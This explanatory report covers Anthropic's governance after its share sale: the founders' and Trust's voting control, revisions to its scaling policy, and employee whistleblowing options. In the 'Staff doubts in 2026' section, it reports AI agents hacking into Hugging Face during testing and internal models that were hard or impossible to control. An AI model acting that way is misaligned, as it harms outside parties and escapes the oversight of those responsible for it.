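The sale also eliminated investors' one guaranteed board seat. Until then, holders of preferred stock elected one director and holders of common stock elected two. Now the founders elect all three directors through the general vote, which they control.

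### When founders disagree or leave

The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If they have no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes are for a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes are too. Other shareholders can then decide the outcome. Deadlock should be rare while all seven founders take part, because seven people voting yes or no always reach a majority unless someone abstains. It becomes more likely if only six or four founders remain, because they could split evenly.

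Class F lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, its 50.1% of the general vote does not shrink as founders leave, so if three remained, two of them could control that vote.

After Class F lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, notes that companies once adopted this structure to resist hostile takeovers and that most large American companies have since abandoned it. An investor who bought a majority of the votes would need years to replace all the shareholder-elected directors, and would still not control the Trust's four seats. Because Class T has no expiry date, Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left.

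### A dispute over a director

The Trust does not have an equally free hand with all four of its seats. Zinner found that one requires an additional approval. For this "designated" director, a disagreement would go as follows:

1. The trustees decide to appoint or remove the director.
2. The board's nominating committee may object.
3. If it does, employees vote on the matter with their Class E stock.

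Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can contest the Trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company," in which a single holder has most of the voting power over the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's voting power, so Amodei can serve on the committee.

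If this check applies only to the designated seat, the Trust can fill three of the seven seats without anyone's agreement, and the founders can also fill three. If the two were in serious conflict, the employees could decide which side holds the majority. This helps explain why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Employees may not be a safer choice than investors. Many joined because they cared about the mission, and they know more about the models than investors do. But they often own stock whose value would fall if a director held back a profitable product, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Rijo found that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor, so a researcher who left for a rival lab in protest would also lose their vote.

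The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Because the Trust appointed both to the board, the trustees have some influence over the committee, but neither member has a background in AI research.

### What became of the shareholder override

According to loops, the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 no longer contained the supermajority override that had worried critics in 2024. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops presumed that any power to dissolve the Trust was in the Trust Agreement, which was still secret.

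Three weeks later, Anthropic published the Trust Agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to the prospectus, meeting a demand Stein-Perlman had made in 2024. Two other complaints about secrecy are also weaker now, because the investors' rights agreement is public and the September charter dropped the 61% rule for certain undisclosed board decisions.

The old 85% threshold may no longer apply. Even if it does, outside investors could not reach it alone, because the founders' 50.1% is enough to block any proposal that all voting shareholders decide together. If the founders supported an override, they would still need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Fried and Reiter had valued the override because it let investors restrain the trustees, but on these numbers it would mainly let the founders do so, with investors' help.

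Some parties could change the structure without a shareholder vote, though Stokel-Walker reports that most changes would need agreement from several parties. The prospectus provides for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have a duty to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but that duty is a weak substitute for the Trust because it leaves them so much discretion. The listing made the duty somewhat easier to enforce, since shareholders now need a smaller holding to sue, about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

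### Whether the Trust can stop a release

Accounts of the Trust's direct powers conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy-setting.

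The prospectus is the better source. Under the September charter, the trustees could veto the conversion of their own share into ordinary stock, but this power protects the Trust and does not extend to the company's products. The charter also required Anthropic to give them advance notice of steps such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. If they objected, they would have to either persuade their directors to act or replace them.

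That could take longer than a release decision allows. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus leaving such a decision to the board. Ordinary corporate law gives a board authority over management, so the Trust's directors could presumably insist on deciding. But they would need a majority and would have to know about the release in time.

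### The founders as stewards

Anthropic defends the arrangement by arguing that different people should protect the mission at different times. In its prospectus, the company calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says the Trust helps it balance its goals responsibly. It says the provisions for a future without the Class T share give it flexibility if circumstances change.

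This arrangement makes sense as protection against pressure from investors, who can no longer elect a director against the founders' wishes. It does less to address the risk that the founders themselves will misjudge a danger, or will race because their rivals do. The Trust is the main check on the founders, but they have influence over it in several ways. They helped choose the first trustees, one of them sits on the committee that must be told about new trustees, and they elect the directors who serve alongside the Trust's.

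Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thinks the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He still finds the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, and he examined it with the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026). Mowshowitz is more troubled by how Anthropic presented itself to investors. He thinks the prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

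The new shareholders also have reasons to be uneasy. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking them for patience while it burns billions of dollars. They cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and would reduce the value of stock held by employees, who might one day have to vote on a director.

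Suppliers have more direct leverage. After the sale, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google about 13.4%. Neither stake carried general voting rights, but Rijo found that Google can tie some of its promised funding to revenue targets, and other contracts release money only as Anthropic takes delivery of chips. Anthropic owed $70.7 billion under its contracts in the 12 months from the end of September. A director who wanted to delay a major model would have to weigh those payments. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has yet used its contractual rights to pressure the company.

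## What safety-minded staff were promised and what power they have

Neither the Trust nor the founders' controlling share gives an ordinary Anthropic employee a say over a model's release. If the Trust chooses a director, employees vote on that director only if a dispute over the choice reaches them. A safety researcher weighing a job offer therefore has to judge how well the company keeps its promises and what an employee can do when it breaks them.

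### What early recruits and backers understood

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued that Anthropic's leaders had given staff and early backers misleading impressions. His main example concerns whether Anthropic would push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing that the company had committed not to. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, which also invested early, had the same understanding. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat rival models on most common benchmarks.

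One writer recalls Anthropic employees answering that holding back had perhaps been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. No public document settles whether Amodei made a promise or his listeners mistakenly thought he had. Either way, a job candidate should put little weight on a spoken assurance that several well-informed people apparently misunderstood.

Samin also accuses Anthropic of working to weaken SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, by opposing its whistleblower protections and its provision for suing developers before any harm occurred. A spokesperson said at the time that Anthropic wanted the bill to focus on frontier safety and avoid inflexible rules. By Samin's own account, Anthropic softened its opposition after its staff pushed back, which is some of the best evidence that employees can influence the company.

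One Anthropic employee replied that a joint effort by the leaders to deceive their staff was extremely implausible, partly because the company is full of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest. The employee thought well-meaning leaders were more likely to go wrong through biased beliefs about what helps the mission, or through selective reporting that doesn't feel like deception. A former OpenAI researcher objected that calling a company "untrustworthy" sets no standard for telling a broken promise from a change of mind. Some of Samin's claims also rest on unnamed sources, which makes them harder to check than the changes to Anthropic's written safety rules. Samin withdrew one quotation that turned out to be someone's recollection of a conversation.

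### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay on the company's plan to go public, quotes the policy's first version as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but in the same document it reserved the right to revise these commitments if other developers did not match them. Employees nevertheless told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast," as Ulysses had himself tied up to resist the sirens.

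The main revisions appear below, largely as the changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes them.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | More flexible tests replace some fixed ones; Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next danger level in advance |
| May 2025 | The security standard then due to take effect no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
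| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to hold back; it adds public safety goals and regular Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | The Trust gains the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic did not always announce which promises it had removed. It did not acknowledge until March 2025 that it had dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. Samin noticed that it had also removed its promise to plan financially for a pause, without mentioning this in the changelog. SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the October 2024 revision, and to 1.7 a year later.

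Through these revisions, Anthropic kept its central commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), as of May 2025, was still a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

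Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the commercial pressure to continue would be strongest. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but this leaves the choice to the company.

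The collective-action argument is serious, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI, an AI governance research group, largely accepted it. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, added that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily have taken it as binding. But rivals were also racing in 2023, and the original promise attracted people because it seemed to hold whatever competitors did.

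### What the Trust did about it

The trustees had a right to be consulted on the February change, but no vote. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. According to Slashdot's summary of Time's story, Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously, so directors the Trust had elected supported it. Neither the policy nor its changelog records what the trustees advised.

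The trustees did gain one power that comes close to a veto. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger rivals already create, the Trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also notes. In other cases the chief executive and the responsible officer decide. But executives approve the report before it reaches the trustees, so they have a large say in whether it relies on the argument about rivals. The board could also amend the rule after consulting the Trust.

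### Leaving and speaking out

Safety researchers can resign, but OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, did so in May 2024. The team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI also dismantled its mission alignment team, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

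OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity (stock they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released most former employees from the restriction.

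Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, and it addressed them publicly only that July, after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disclosed them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company was removing the clauses and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so and that some agreements had been "unclear" on this. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. The current scaling policy bars non-disparagement clauses that would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself, but it does not bar clauses that restrict other criticism.

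In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that tolerates open criticism
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

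Anthropic's scaling policy now largely meets the first request. It meets only part of the second, because anonymous reports stay inside the company, and it does not meet the fourth at all.

### Reporting a danger

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy anonymously, and at least one of the executives who may receive a report does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The board gets quarterly updates. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees an informal way to ask whether something might be a violation (Anthropic 2026). AIWI, which studies whistleblowing at AI companies, points out that this channel does not cover every kind of legal violation or misconduct. Anthropic handles the rest under other policies.

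A more basic limit is that the channel covers only breaches of the rules, while the most important changes at Anthropic came through amendments to them. An employee who thought the February 2026 rewrite betrayed the mission would have had no breach to report, because the board had followed the procedure for changing the policy.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

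SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an ordinary product team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It does not protect disclosures to journalists. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but Anthropic meets its legal obligations through documents separate from its scaling policy, so violating that policy does not necessarily break the law.

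Since the share sale, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected Anthropic employees who report that the company has defrauded shareholders. That could help an employee who believes Anthropic has misled investors about a model's risks, but not one who objects that it disclosed a risk and went ahead anyway.

### How stock weakens these options

Stock can affect an employee's judgment even if nobody threatens them, because they can lose money both by resigning after a failed protest and by successfully delaying a model. A hypothetical employee with 20,000 unvested shares would have $1.66 million in stock at Anthropic's offer price. Resigning would normally forfeit all of it. If they stayed and persuaded the company to hold back a model, a 10% fall in the share price would cost them $166,000.

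Going public makes it easier for employees to afford to leave once they can sell their vested shares. But the daily share price also lets them see how much money their caution could cost them. Selling early would reduce this conflict of interest, but many don't. For example, the former OpenAI researcher who criticized Samin's case disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares.

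Employees have far more power when they act together than when they resign one at a time, as OpenAI's staff showed when they forced Altman's return in 2023. But those employees also stood to gain financially from his return. There has not yet been a comparable revolt to delay a profitable model.

### Staff doubts in 2026

Concern among employees became much more visible in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted an unnamed source familiar with the labs, who described "a lot of real concern internally" after OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and Fortune's coverage (2026) included the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Others spoke out without leaving, including Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager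 at Anthropic, who backed the Pacing the Frontier petition and said the pace of AI pressures labs to cut corners on safety.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It appeared on November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

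OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Mills's sources were anonymous and were not a survey, so Mills cannot show what share of staff agree. But the number of people who took their worries to a reporter suggests that internal channels had not satisfied them.

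The companies' formal structures did not predict which would be more cautious that summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said it needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. The companies were judging different models, so this does not prove that OpenAI had become the safer employer.

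### Whether to take the job

The usual argument for joining a frontier lab is the one Anthropic made at its founding, that some safety research requires access to the most advanced models, which only a few companies have. Leike's move fits that argument, since he left OpenAI over its priorities and continued similar work at Anthropic, another frontier lab. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, has long judged these jobs case by case. It thinks they may be the most useful option for some people and seriously harmful for others, depending largely on the role.

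Samin asks people considering non-safety jobs at Anthropic to examine its record closely, and asks current staff to consider no longer advancing its models' general capabilities. Kokotajlo's departure raises a harder problem, which affects safety researchers too, because good work on one model may not matter if the people in charge make bad decisions about the next. Even a relatively favorable outside researcher, who called Anthropic the best-governed company trying to build human-level AI, credited its executives, not the Trust. On this evidence, the Trust is a weak reason to join, and what the job involves and how easily one could leave it should count for more.

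One Anthropic employee wrote down what would be grounds for quitting, some before joining and others later, as topics such as the Trust and the scaling policy came up. The list included Anthropic becoming bad for the world on balance, the Trust being abolished without a good replacement, a severe or willful violation of the scaling policy, and loss of trust in the leaders' integrity. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay. A critic asked what would count as a violation if the company could rewrite the policy whenever it became too burdensome. A better list would name particular promises and quote their wording from the day the employee joined.

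A candidate can put these questions to any lab and ask to see the documents before signing:

| Question | Where to find the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who can stop a release over the chief executive's objection? | The safety policy, the certificate of incorporation and any trust or foundation agreement |
| Who can weaken the safety policy, and has the company done so without announcing it? | The policy's amendment clause, and its earlier versions compared side by side |
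| Would I see the full risk assessment of a model I helped build? | The policy's rules on internal access and redaction |
| Can I report a danger to someone outside management, and does the law protect my role? | The whistleblower policy and the written job description |
| What could I say publicly after leaving? | The employment contract and the standard severance agreement |
| What would I lose if I resigned, criticized the company or joined a rival? | The equity plan and the individual grant agreement |
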